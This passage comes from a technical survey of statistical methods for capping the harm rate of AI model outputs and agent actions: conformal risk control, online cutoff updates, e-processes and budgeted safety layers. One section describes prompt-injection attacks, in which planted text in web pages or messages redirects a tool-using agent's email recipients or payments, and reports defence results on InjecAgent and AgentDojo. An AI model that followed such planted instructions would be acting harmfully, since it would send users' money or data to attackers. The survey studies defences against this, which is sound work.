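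With a measure like this, the observed risk can dip below the limit at one cutoff by luck and rise again at a stricter one. A rule that picks the least restrictive acceptable cutoff tends to select one at such a dip. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses for which the rule's average risk gets arbitrarily close to B, the worst possible value, whatever the limit. They also propose replacing the loss at each cutoff with the highest loss the case would incur at that cutoff or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but it can be very conservative unless the original loss was nearly monotone, meaning it hardly ever rose as the cutoff tightened.

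*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning that adding or removing one calibration case should hardly change the risk of the chosen cutoff. If leaving out each case in turn raises the average loss by at most β, then a rule that would limit the risk to α − β with all the labels known limits it to α when the new case's label is unknown. For monotone losses β is zero, and for other losses developers allow for it by aiming for α − β instead of α.

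The price can be high. For an arbitrary loss between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos proves a bound that depends on the number of calibration cases and of candidate cutoffs. With 1,000 cases and 101 cutoffs it adds 7.5 percentage points, which is useless for a limit of 2%. The bound is much better for the error rate among released answers, provided that the scores rank the answers well. Here β depends on K, the largest number of places in the ranking by which the cutoff moves when one case is left out:

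β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

If K averages 5, with n = 1,000 and α = 2%, β is about one percentage point, which is still half of the limit. The paper's final bound on the error rate also leaves out a step. β applies to a loss averaged over all requests, so the excess among released answers can be as large as β divided by the share released. If the system releases half of its answers, that excess can reach two percentage points.

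Learn then Test can also handle risks that are not monotone. One version tests the cutoffs in a fixed order, from strictest to laxest, and stops at the first that fails. It can select an unsafe cutoff only if the first unsafe one passes, which again happens with probability at most δ.

Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing a loss that can only fall as the cutoff tightens. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a gate that releases, withholds or escalates a language model's answer. The loss multiplies a number for how far the gate lets the answer through by a number for whether the answer is bad. Tightening the gate can only reduce the first number and doesn't change the second. Developers need labels for the second number only during calibration, because the gate depends only on the score when in use.

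But the limit then covers harm per request, not per released answer. Chen and Li calibrated a model that withholds its answers to mathematics problems when it is unsure. The model was supposed to submit wrong answers to at most 6.5% of problems. On the DAPO benchmark, it submitted wrong answers to 7.1%, slightly above the limit, as can happen when a guarantee holds on average. It submitted answers to only 41% of the problems, though, so about 17% of its submitted answers were wrong. On the Omni-MATH benchmark, it submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of problems, but about a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong.

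### How much must the system decline?

A better calibration rule cannot rescue a policy that does too much harm to begin with. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the smallest share of cases that a system has to decline if the average loss among its *released* outputs is to stay within α. Let μ be the average loss with no filter, M the largest loss that any output can have, and p the share released. The released outputs contribute at most αp to the total. The declined ones account for at most M(1 − p), so

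μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

and therefore, if μ is greater than α,

share declined = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

The assistant produces harmful drafts for 6% of requests. If at most 2% of its released responses may be harmful, it has to decline at least 0.04/0.98, or 4.1%, of requests. For every 1,000 requests, a perfect filter could achieve this by blocking 41 of the 60 harmful drafts, which leaves 19 harmful responses among the 959 released. With the original limit of 2% of all requests, the minimum is (μ − α)/M, or 4%.

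The two minimums differ more when the policy is worse. One of Kotte's tasks was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, where the loss measures how far the model's list is from the correct one. A model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24, so it has to decline at least 15.6% of texts to keep the average among released outputs at 0.10. A model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.42 and has to decline at least 35.6%. If no output could have a loss above 0.5, the larger model's minimum would rise from 15.6% to 35%, because each declined text would remove less of the total loss.

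These minimums assume a filter that ranks outputs perfectly. If the assistant's filter gave random scores, the operator would have to block two thirds of all requests to cut harm from 6% of requests to 2%. The harmful share of released responses would stay at 6% however many requests were blocked, because a random filter removes harmful and harmless drafts in equal proportion.

Real filters fall in between. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and limit, with limits of up to 20% and δ = 0.1. The method found an acceptable cutoff in 51 of them using Hoeffding's inequality, and in 80 (11%) using a bound that adapts to the observed losses. The cutoffs it found were reliable. Over five random splits, one of 409 exceeded its limit on the test data with the adaptive bound, and one of 261 with Hoeffding's inequality. The main obstacle was the models' error rate. On the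 NQ Open trivia questions, the average loss was 0.80, and no cutoff passed even with a limit of 20%.

The algebra is elementary, as Kotte acknowledges, but it lets developers check whether a new filter is practical before they build a calibration set for it. They can estimate μ from a few hundred labelled responses and see whether the operator could accept the minimum share of refusals. If not, they need a safer policy. The check also has to use data from the intended setting, since cutoffs calibrated on one data set let harm exceed the limit in 14 of 16 transfers to another.

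### One limit for many kinds of action

Harm can also be concentrated in one type of request while the overall rate stays within the limit. Suppose 50 of the assistant's 1,000 calibration requests concern medication. Conformal risk control allows 19 harmful releases in total, and if all of them concern medication, 38% of the medication requests lead to harm. A recommender system with one limit for adults' and children's accounts could have the same problem.

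*Beyond Aggregate Risk* examines this for agents that call software tools. A call to send an email has several fields, such as a recipient and a body. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an incoming message to make the agent send money or information elsewhere. Outside text may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. The paper sorts fields by role. Recipients and payment accounts have the role "target", and other roles include "credential", "command" and "content". A violation occurs when outside text changes a field against the user's wishes and the filter lets the field through.

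If a role makes up a share p of all fields, an overall limit of α only guarantees that the violation rate in that role stays below α/p. Targets made up about 12% of fields, so an overall limit of 1% allows violations in up to about 8% of targets. In 10,000 fields, for example, all 100 permitted violations could fall on the 1,200 targets. To guarantee 1% for targets with only an overall limit, an operator would have to lower that limit to 0.12%, and the filter would then block many harmless fields in other roles.

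In tests on InjecAgent, a collection of such attacks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini had violations in 2.9% of all fields, well under the overall limit of 10%, even though the filter let through every attacked target field. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, the same limit led to violations in 1.1% to 5.0% of target fields, depending on the model. The highest figure, for GPT-4o, is an average over 20 random splits, but a single split gave 10.5%.

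The remedy is to run conformal risk control separately for each role, giving each role its own limit and cutoff. With a 1% limit for targets, all six models averaged between 0% and 0.3% violations on AgentDojo. This comparison is biased towards separate cutoffs because the overall limit was ten times as high. The InjecAgent result is better evidence that an average can hide a complete failure in one role.

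Separate cutoffs make the agent less useful. With no defence, agents completed 35.1% of their tasks. When the system rejected every call with a flagged field, they completed 27.4% under the overall limit and 9.9% under separate cutoffs. When it instead replaced flagged fields with values from a trusted source, they completed 35.0% under the overall limit and 25.2% under separate cutoffs. All these figures come from recorded runs, in which the agent could not try something else after a rejection.

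Each role also needs enough calibration data. Targets had 145 to 531 fields per model, enough for a limit of 1%. Credentials, such as passwords, never had more than 22, and some splits had none. With 22 fields, the lowest limit that conformal risk control can meet is 1/23, or 4.3%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* therefore pools credentials with targets and commands and sets one cutoff for all three. The agents had no credential violations in the tests, but the guarantee covers only the group's average, so credentials alone could still exceed the limit. A separate high-probability guarantee of 1% for credentials would need about 300 fields with no violations, and there were only about 91 across all six models.

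## How can a threshold be adjusted while the policy is running?

A cutoff that developers choose from March's calibration data may be too lax by June, when users send a different mix of requests. They could recalibrate every few months, but harm might exceed the limit between recalibrations. An online rule avoids the wait by moving the cutoff slightly after every request.

### The update rule

Suppose the assistant's filter releases a draft if its score is below a cutoff q, and a reviewer checks each released response at once. Let e be 1 if the system released a harmful response and 0 otherwise. (If the filter blocked the draft, e is 0.) After each request, the rule sets

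new q = q − η(e − α)

where α is the harm limit and η is the step size. With α = 0.02 and η = 0.05, a harmful release lowers the cutoff by 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, and any other outcome raises it by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. It therefore takes 49 requests without harm to undo one harmful release. If exactly one request in 50 leads to harm, which is the 2% limit, the cutoff ends up where it started. If harm is more frequent the cutoff falls, and if harm is rarer it rises.

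Gibbs and Candès published the idea in 2021 as *adaptive conformal inference*. Their version moves the cutoff indirectly. The system keeps recalculating the cutoff from recent labelled cases, much as conformal risk control does, but it uses a working target αₜ instead of α. This target falls after a harmful release and rises after any other outcome. On a given day αₜ may be 0.5% or 5% while the harm limit is still 2%, so an operator who logs αₜ as "the limit" would record policy changes that nobody made. Researchers call the version that moves the cutoff directly *quantile tracking*.

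### The guarantee on average harm

Each update changes q by −η(e − α). Adding up the updates for T requests gives

q_end − q_start = −η · Σ(e − α)

and dividing by −ηT gives

average harm rate − α = (q_start − q_end) / (ηT)

If q stays in a range of width 1, the average harm rate over T requests is within 1/(ηT) of the limit. With η = 0.05, the rate is within 2 percentage points of the limit after 1,000 requests and within 0.2 points after 10,000.

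The threshold q can never fall below −0.049. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so when q is 0 or less the filter blocks every draft, no harm can occur, and q rises again. But q can rise past 1 if harm stays below 2% even with every draft released. The operator can prevent this by capping q at 1. The cap can only make the cutoff stricter than the formula would, so average harm still exceeds the limit by at most about 1/(ηT), though it may now be well below the limit.

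Putting a floor of 0 on q would be a mistake. Suppose q is 0.001 and a harmful draft with a score of 0 gets through. Without a floor, q drops to −0.048 and the filter blocks the next 49 requests. With a floor, q drops only to 0 and returns to 0.001 after one blocked request, so another harmful draft can get through. In the worst case, half of all requests would lead to harm. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proves the guarantee for the version with a working target, and also lets the target move past both ends of its natural range.

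The calculation requires no assumptions about the filter or the requests, not even that the requests are exchangeable, so the guarantee holds under any distribution shift. Even if the filter's scores are random, the rule keeps average harm within about 2% by blocking as many requests as necessary. Meeting the limit on average is therefore not evidence that the filter works well.

The guarantee also applies to observed harm and does not provide a confidence bound on the policy's true harm rate. Concluding partway through deployment that the true rate has exceeded the limit requires an anytime-valid method.

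### What can happen in a single period

The same sum works for any stretch of K requests:

harm rate in the stretch = α + (fall in q) / (ηK)

If q falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over 100 requests, the harm rate in that stretch is 0.02 + 0.4/5, or 10%. The average over 10,000 requests can still be within 0.2 percentage points of the limit. Opoku and Banahene give an example with a 10% limit and η = 0.02, in which 120 requests with a violation rate of 20% lower the working target by 0.24.

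Only harmful releases can lower the cutoff, each by at most 0.049. If conditions change so that the cutoff should be 0.3 instead of 0.7, at least nine harmful releases must occur before it gets there (0.4/0.049 is 8.2), however good the filter is. The method is therefore unsuitable for harms that must not happen even once. A slow change causes no such burst of harm, because the cutoff adjusts along the way while the harm rate still looks normal.

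### Choosing the step size

A larger step size makes the rule faster and the guarantee tighter, but it also makes the cutoff jump around more. In June, the assistant's harm rate was 3.1% with a cutoff of 0.7 and 1.8% with a cutoff of 0.6. If the rate changes linearly between those points, a cutoff of about 0.615 would give a harm rate of 2%.

| | η = 0.005 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Change after a harmful release | −0.0049 | −0.049 |
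| Requests needed to get halfway from 0.7 to 0.615, on average | about 1,070 | about 107 |
| Typical fluctuation around 0.615 afterwards | ±0.02 | ±0.06 |
| Resulting variation in the harm rate | ±0.3 points | ±0.8 points |
| Guarantee after 10,000 requests | within 2 points | within 0.2 points |

With η = 0.5, the guarantee would be ten times tighter again, but a single harmful release would lower the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.21. The assistant would then refuse a large share of harmless requests until the cutoff recovered, so few people would want to use this setting.

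The right step size depends on how fast conditions change, which the operator doesn't know in advance. DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès, runs several step sizes side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well.

Another option is to adapt the PID controller from control engineering, which is used to keep a car at a set speed. It responds to the current error (the proportional part), the accumulated error (the integral part) and where the error is heading (the derivative part). Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani adapted this idea to cutoffs in 2023. Quantile tracking supplies the proportional part. Since q is already a running total of past errors, an integral term makes a difference only if it grows faster than that total. It then corrects small excesses gently and large ones forcefully. The method replaces the derivative part with a forecast of the next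 scores. If difficult requests peak every weekend, a forecast can lower the cutoff on Friday, before any harm occurs. A bad forecast moves the cutoff the wrong way until feedback corrects it.

### Late and missing verdicts

So far, we have assumed that a reviewer checks each response as soon as it is released. In practice, verdicts may arrive days later. Suppose the assistant handles 200 more requests before each verdict arrives. In the worst case, all 200 lead to harm before the first verdict lowers the cutoff. The number of harmful releases can then exceed 2% of requests by about 217, compared with 21 without the delay. Over 10,000 requests, the guaranteed limit on this excess rises from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

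Delay also makes the cutoff overshoot. Once q has fallen far enough, verdicts on responses from before the fall keep arriving and push it lower. The same thing later happens when q rises. With the straight-line figures for June and η = 0.05, the swings die out slowly at a delay of 200 requests and grow at delays beyond about 240. Cutting η to 0.005 removes the overshoot at a delay of 200, but the cutoff then takes ten times as long to adapt. Speeding up the reviews is a better way to make it adapt faster than raising η.

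A more cautious rule counts every release as harmful until the verdict arrives. It lowers q by 0.049 on release and adds back 0.05 if the response turns out to be harmless. This restores the original guarantee but limits how many responses can await review. If the cutoff q starts at 0.7, about 14 unreviewed releases would bring it to zero and block everything (or about 140 with η = 0.005). The method suits an agent that makes a few large payments a day much better than a busy chatbot.

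Most responses will never get a verdict. If reviewers check a random tenth of requests and the rule updates only on those, the guarantee applies to the checked requests. The rest should have the same harm rate apart from chance, but collecting 10,000 verdicts takes 100,000 requests. The sample has to be random, and operators are most likely to go wrong by relying on user complaints instead, because complaints cost less than reviews. If users report only half of the harmful responses, the rule keeps reported harm at 2% while the true rate is 4%.

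### When blocked actions reveal nothing

If a filter blocks an agent's payment, nobody finds out whether the payment would have gone to a fraudster. Quantile tracking works without this information because a blocked action does no harm, so e is 0 whatever the action would have done. The guarantee per request is therefore unaffected.

Recalculating the cutoff from recent cases is more dangerous. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6, and in the last 1,000 requests the filter released 15 harmful payments and blocked 40 others that would have been harmful. If the developers leave blocked payments out of the harm count, they would count 15 harmful payments at 0.6 and at every laxer cutoff. Conformal risk control with a 2% limit allows 19, so it would pick a cutoff that releases everything, and the harm rate would rise to 5.5%. If the developers instead count every blocked payment as harmful, they can loosen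 the cutoff only enough to release four of the blocked payments, even if the filter has become far too strict.

To learn what blocked actions would do, the operator can let a small random share through. If one blocked payment in 100 goes ahead, each payment allowed through counts as 100 in the calculation. These large weights make the estimates noisy, as in off-policy evaluation, and any harm from the allowed payments is real. For text, the operator doesn't need to let anything through, since reviewers can read the blocked drafts.

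Quantile tracking can test whether a laxer cutoff is safe only by using it. Suppose a new version of the assistant causes harm in only 0.5% of requests at a cutoff of 0.7. The rule will loosen the cutoff until harm is back at 2% or q reaches its cap, so the 2% limit acts as a target. An operator who would rather keep the lower harm rate can cap q at the calibrated value of 0.7 instead of at 1, which never weakens the guarantee.

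If the limit applies to released responses instead of requests, a blocked request doesn't count towards the average, so a rule that follows this definition updates only after a release. Once q falls to zero, there are no more releases, and the filter blocks everything until someone resets it.

### Does it help to favour similar prompts?

The version with a working target requires choosing which past cases to calibrate on, usually a window of the most recent ones. But if the assistant suddenly gets many questions about medication, medication questions from three weeks ago may be more informative than yesterday's questions about cooking.

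PromptShift-CRC represents each prompt as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and gives past prompts more weight the closer they are to the current one. When the current prompt is unlike any past prompt, a gate shifts the weight to the most recent cases. The online update then adjusts the working target as usual.

Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run guarantee is the same for any weights. Even a method with absurd weights would meet the target violation rate on average, so the long-run average can't be used to compare methods. They therefore measured the violation rate just after each change in conditions, over the first 150 prompts in most experiments, against a target of 10%. Here the system predicts an upper limit on each response's risk, and a violation is a response whose actual risk is higher.

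One set of tests used five kinds of synthetic data with 30 runs each. In another, GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. To create sudden changes, the team grouped the prompts into four bands by the prompts' own toxicity.

| Method | Violations after a change, synthetic data | Violations after a change, toxicity data |
|---|---|---|
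| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Same, without similarity weights | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary short window with the online update | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the online update | 21.4% | 11.2% |

Nearly all of the effect comes from the online update. Similarity weights made no difference on the toxicity data and very slightly increased violations on the synthetic data, where they also allowed slightly lower thresholds. DtACI had a rate of 7.9% on the synthetic data, although it was a little more cautious than necessary overall. Because a method can always reduce violations by being stricter, Opoku and Banahene also compared PromptShift-CRC with ordinary windows at equal strictness. The average difference was at most 0.55 percentage points in every setting.

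PromptShift-CRC's one remaining advantage is that it performed like a middling window in every setting and never like the worst. The best window was the shortest on the synthetic data and the longest on the toxicity data, and an operator can't know beforehand which will be best. Opoku and Banahene claim no other advantage. They fixed most of their criteria before seeing the results, and the results went against their method, so the negative finding deserves some trust.

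In the experiments on MMLU, a set of exam questions, every online method met the 10% target, but this guarantee meant little. The small model was wrong so often that the predicted risk was nearly always close to 1, and a rule that intervened whenever it exceeded 0.5 would have stopped at least 99.9% of the model's answers.

These results don't show what would happen under a 2% limit, because the lowest target tested was 5%, the models were small, and the true risk of every response became known immediately. If verdicts are late or missing, an operator will probably gain more from improving the reviews than from improving the weights.

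### Spreading a budget over the remaining steps

For an agent that acts over many steps, the harm limit often applies to the total cost of an episode. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns such a budget into an allowance for each step:

allowance = (budget − cost so far) / steps left

A safety layer estimates the cost of each action the policy proposes and substitutes a safer action if the estimate exceeds an allowance. The allowance is the remaining cost budget divided by the number of remaining steps, so it changes as the policy runs. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the allowance starts at 0.1. If the agent has accumulated a cost of 9 by step 50, the allowance falls to 1/50, or 0.02. In Tomashevskiy's driving experiments, the layer also multiplies the allowance by a factor of at most 1,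 which is smaller when traffic is dense or changing rapidly.

The total can't exceed the budget, because no step may spend more than what is left. This assumes that the cost estimates are right and that a sufficiently safe action always exists. (The paper's own theorem asks for more than it needs. It assumes that the allowances add up to no more than the budget, but if the agent spends nothing, they add up to about 52.)

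Tomashevskiy describes how the allowance tightens as the agent uses up its budget, but the formula also loosens the allowance when the agent has used little. If the agent has used only 2 of its budget of 10 by step 80, it has 8 left for the last 20 steps, and the allowance rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per step. If it has used nothing by the final step, it may use all 10 on a single action, a hundred times the initial allowance.

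Whether this is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. For harm that accumulates, such as wear on a machine or a worker's yearly radiation dose, the total is what matters, so using the remainder late does no extra damage. In these experiments, a car's cost reflects how close it comes to other vehicles, and eighty careful steps don't make passing close to a cyclist on the eighty-first any safer. The agent may also save its riskiest actions for the end of each episode, or of each month if the budget is monthly.

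The simplest remedy is to cap the allowance at its starting value. In the example, the allowance then stays at 0.1 after step 80, and the total is at most 4 of the permitted 10. The agent earns less reward, but the operator gets a limit on single actions as well as on the total.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on four simulated driving tasks (merging, highway driving, crossing an intersection and driving on a racetrack), each with four levels of change in traffic conditions. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% without the safety layer to 0.7% with it, but on the merging task with the greatest change, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. Tomashevskiy compared the method only with an unprotected policy, so the results don't show whether an adjustable allowance is better than a fixed one. The metrics also didn't include reward, so they don't rule out that the car avoided collisions by braking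 too often.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), Tomashevskiy adjusted the limit using the remaining budget and forecasts of traffic conditions. The comparison included a fixed limit and covered a single merging task, with 30 runs.

| Method | Safety violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraint | 4.8 | 119.5 |
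| Adaptive constraints | 1.6 | 109.7 |

The fixed constraint alone removed 97% of the violations. The adaptive constraints removed two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced reward by another 8%. A stricter fixed constraint might have achieved the same for a similar loss of reward, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the budget formula from that of the forecasts.

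*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also by Tomashevskiy, offers operators who dislike late loosening a threshold that can tighten from its normal value τ₀ but never loosen beyond it, even when the agent behaves well. The method divides the change in conditions that a model forecasts by the largest change from which the agent has reliably recovered in the past. If this ratio, ρ, is above 1, the threshold drops to τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1), where λ sets the strength of the response. Otherwise it stays at τ₀.

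In a simulated merging task, the full method reduced the violation rate from 6.9% to 4.4% in the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic. A version that only filtered actions, without changing the agent's training, had a rate of 5.1% in those steps but a lower rate than the full method later on (3.1% versus 4.0%). The simulated traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained hundreds of changes. The results are therefore better evidence that the filter helps in unstable traffic than that it helps an agent recover from a single change. They also don't include a comparison with a fixed threshold.

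### Policies that take the limit as an input

A filter can only accept or reject what the policy proposes. Developers can instead train a policy that takes the harm limit as an input, along with the situation, and behaves more cautiously when the limit is lower. An operator can then change the limit without retraining the policy.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early method of this kind, CCPO. CCPO collects data at only three limits, 20, 40 and 60 units of cost per episode, and from these learns to predict the reward and cost of actions at other limits. It then calculates which actions would be best within each limit and trains a single network to imitate them. SaFormer, from the same year, learned from recorded episodes instead of collecting new data.

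Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five simulated robot tasks with 13 limits from 10 to 70. On average, cost exceeded the limit by 0.2 to 3.1 units, depending on the task. When they gave a standard algorithm the limit as an extra input, the excess was 2.8 to 23.7 units. On the task with a four-legged robot, blending two policies trained at neighbouring limits gave an excess of 0.2 units, compared with 3.1 for CCPO. CCPO did not reliably keep cost within the limit it received, so users cannot treat that limit as a guarantee.

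A more recent experiment shows why an operator might want a different limit for each task. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained policies on six simulated robot tasks, first with a limit suited to each task and then with a limit of 20 for all. They trained each policy at a single limit, so they did not test policies like CCPO. The table gives the results for a standard algorithm that was given the true costs.

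| Task | Own limit | Reward at own limit | Reward at 20 | Cost at own limit | Cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | 5.0 | 19.7 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 36.2 | 19.8 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 38.3 | 18.5 |

The common limit was too strict for the two hardest tasks, where reward fell by 62% and 71%, and too lax for the first three. In Walker2d, cost quadrupled while reward rose by less than 1%.

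The number 20 refers to time steps in which a robot moved too fast in the first three tasks, and to collisions in the others. Li and colleagues chose the limits for each task to make the benchmark informative, which is reasonable for research. In a real deployment, a task's difficulty would not by itself justify allowing twice as many collisions.

An operator who raises the policy's input threshold from 20 to 40 because a task is hard has raised the harm limit. The operator can also adjust the input to keep harm within a fixed limit. For example, if the limit is 20 but the policy's actual harm is 23 when the input is 20, the operator can leave the limit at 20 and lower the input to 17, or let an online rule find the right value.

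Li and colleagues tried a fixed version of this correction on the Goal task. One of their policies relied on a learned cost model that underestimated harm, and the policy's true cost was 27 under a limit of 20. Training it with lower targets of 18, 15 and 10 reduced the cost, but the policy earned less reward for a given level of safety than one with a better cost model.

An adjustable input also complicates the safety test. A test with the input at 20 cannot establish how safe the same policy is at 25, because the network may behave quite differently there. Testing all 13 of Yao and colleagues' settings means dividing δ by 13, unless the developers test from the strictest to the laxest and stop at the first failure. Either way, the result covers only the settings they tested. Lowering the input, unlike lowering a filter's cutoff, might even increase total harm, so an operator who wants the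 guarantee should restrict the input to values that have passed.

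## Can a guarantee hold at every moment and after the data change?

The safety test's error probability holds only if the developers look at the data once, after a number of cases fixed in advance. An operator who monitors the assistant during use will look far more often. Suppose the true harm rate is exactly 2%, and the operator runs the exact binomial test after 149 cases, again after 236 and again after 313, stopping at the first pass. Each test alone passes just under 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one passes is 9.3%, and further looks raise it. The online update rule can run indefinitely, but it controls only average observed harm and gives no confidence bound. An anytime-valid method keeps the error probability at or below δ however often the operator looks and whenever they stop.

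### Evidence as a running bet

Most anytime-valid methods use an *e-process*, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the assistant's harm rate is at least 2%, so strong evidence against it means that harm is below the limit. The evidence starts at 1, and after each labelled case the operator multiplies it by

1 + 0.5 · (0.02 − L)

where L is 1 if the response was harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmless case multiplies the evidence by 1.01 and a harmful one by 0.51.

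This is the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the next response will be harmless. If the true harm rate is 2%, the bet is fair, because 0.98 × 1.01 + 0.02 × 0.51 = 1. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. For any process that starts at 1, never goes below zero and never has an expected gain, Ville's inequality states that

P(the process ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

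To see why, suppose the gambler plans to stop at $20. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were above 5%, the plan would be worth more than the starting $1 on average, but no stopping plan can make fair or losing bets profitable. With δ = 0.05, the operator can therefore declare the assistant within its limit as soon as the evidence reaches 20.

This takes 302 cases if none are harmful, and each harmful case adds about 68. The fixed test needs only 149 harmless cases. The operator could match that by raising the stake from 0.5 to 1/0.98, the highest value that keeps the evidence from going negative, but then a single harmful case would permanently reduce the evidence to zero.

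The stake also affects which safe policies are likely to pass. With a stake of 0.5, a policy with a true harm rate of 1% needs about 960 cases on average to pass. But if the true rate is above about 1.46%, the evidence shrinks in the long run, so a policy with a rate of 1.7% will probably never pass, even though it meets the limit. With a stake of 0.15, that policy would need about 12,400 cases. Since nobody knows the true rate in advance, practical methods use the earlier cases to set each stake. The guarantee still holds if each stake is fixed before the next label is known.

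This test works even if cases aren't independent or exchangeable. The hypothesis only has to imply that each new case has at least a 2% chance of being harmful, whatever came before. But if the harm rate varies, evidence that reaches 20 counts only against the claim that the rate was at least 2% at *every* request, so the rate could still be 2% or higher today. Suppose the assistant's harm rate is 1% for 10,000 requests and then jumps to 3.1%. By then, so much evidence has built up that it typically takes about 2,500 more requests to fall below 20.

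An operator can detect the jump by running the opposite bet, which gains from harmful cases, and restarting it regularly. With the best stake, it takes about 1,100 labelled requests on average to establish that a rate of 3.1% exceeds the limit. If reviewers check only a tenth of requests, the system handles about 11,000 requests in that time.

### One e-process for each cutoff

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses e-processes to choose a cutoff while a system is running. The main example is a hospital with its own model for answering clinical questions. An automatic checker passes or fails each answer, and at most 5% of the released answers are allowed to fail. The model keeps training on the hospital's data, so any fixed set of calibration cases soon comes from an outdated version of the model.

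The method starts with a list of candidate cutoffs, 15 in the experiments. Each has its own e-process, which the system updates with every answer that the cutoff would release, whether or not the system released it. Testing 15 cutoffs gives 15 chances of a false result, so each one gets an error probability of δ/30. With δ = 0.05, a cutoff's e-process must reach 600 instead of 20. At the stake used above, this takes 643 cases without harm. The system then uses the laxest cutoff that has reached this level, or releases nothing if none has.

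The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The model and its scores stay fixed between an answer and its verdict. Operators can ensure this by updating the model only between rounds.
- The failure rate among released answers never falls as the cutoff gets laxer. Khosravi and Huo adjust the scores on held-out data to achieve this, but the adjustment may stop working as the model changes.
- The laxest safe cutoff never becomes stricter over time.

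The method doesn't require exchangeability, but the last assumption rules out the kind of shift that made the assistant's old cutoff unsafe in June. A second version discards all its evidence and restarts at set intervals. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 answers, and after each restart a cutoff needs roughly 100 to 400 answers to qualify again. This version still requires that the most lenient safe cutoff move by at most one step on the list within an interval.

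Their main theorem also allows a margin above the limit α. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers never exceeds α by more than this margin, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number released. For 1,000 released answers and δ = 0.05, a bound of this type has a margin of about 3.9 percentage points at a single moment, and the margin must be wider for the bound to hold at every moment. This may be tolerable with a limit of 25% but not with a limit of 2%.

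In practice the method did better than the theorem promises. Khosravi and Huo replayed answers to eight sets of questions, on which the models failed 5% to 34% of the time. None of the 480 runs exceeded its limit. At the limits the paper highlights, which range from 5% to 25%, the method released 29% to 72% of answers, while conformal risk control released nothing on six of the eight sets. (The paper describes each highlighted limit as the strictest at which at least one of three offline methods released something. On two of the sets, however, its results show all three releasing nothing.)

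In another experiment, the models actually trained between rounds. None of the 100 runs exceeded its limit, and the method released at least half of the answers, but the limits were loose, at 15% to 40%. The runs also reused the same 10,300 answers in shuffled order, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 separate deployments.

The hardest tests reordered the answers to create abrupt shifts. Again, no run exceeded its limit, but in 9 of the 16 settings the method released no answers in any run. The abstract's claim that the method released some answers in every setting is therefore wrong.

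The method also needs a verdict on every answer, including those it withholds. If the checker judges only released answers, it provides no new evidence about laxer cutoffs, so they can never qualify. Checking every answer is easy for a program that compares each one with a known solution in microseconds, but it is a serious problem for human reviewers. Khosravi and Huo describe a variant that checks a random share of answers. Checking one in ten makes the expected wait for a cutoff to qualify up to about ten times as long.

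### Sixteen transfers to new data

In Kotte's experiment, the target was an average loss of at most 10% among released outputs, and cutoffs set on one data set missed it on another in 14 of 16 transfers. The shifts were large, from news reports to social media posts or Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to Google queries. Kotte also tried an online rule with seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, and it missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers at every step size. In the transfers where it met the target, it released almost nothing.

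An error in the paper's formula for the online rule may have contributed to the rule's results. The system releases an output if its reliability score is at or above the cutoff, so the cutoff should rise after a bad output, but the formula lowers it. The results look consistent with that formula. On the social media posts, for example, the smallest model released 99% of its outputs, with an average loss of 53%. With the step size used there (0.01), a correct rule without limits on the cutoff would have kept the average loss per post within about 8 points of the target over the 1,287 posts.

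A correct rule would probably still have missed the target, because it controls loss per output *produced*, and the target concerns outputs *released*.

Kotte then ran an anytime-valid monitor on the same transfers. For each cutoff, the monitor keeps an upper confidence bound, valid at all times, on the average loss. It releases outputs only at a cutoff whose bound is within the target. No cutoff met this condition in any of the 16 transfers, so the monitor withheld every output.

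This was the right response. Without a filter, the models' average loss on the new data was 40% to 84%. Even a perfect filter would have had to withhold between a third and five sixths of the outputs to bring the average loss among the rest down to 10%, and the real scores were much less reliable. The data never showed that the outputs above any cutoff were good enough, so releasing them would have been risky. The fixed cutoffs released outputs anyway, and in the 14 transfers where they failed, the average loss among released outputs was 19% to 100%.

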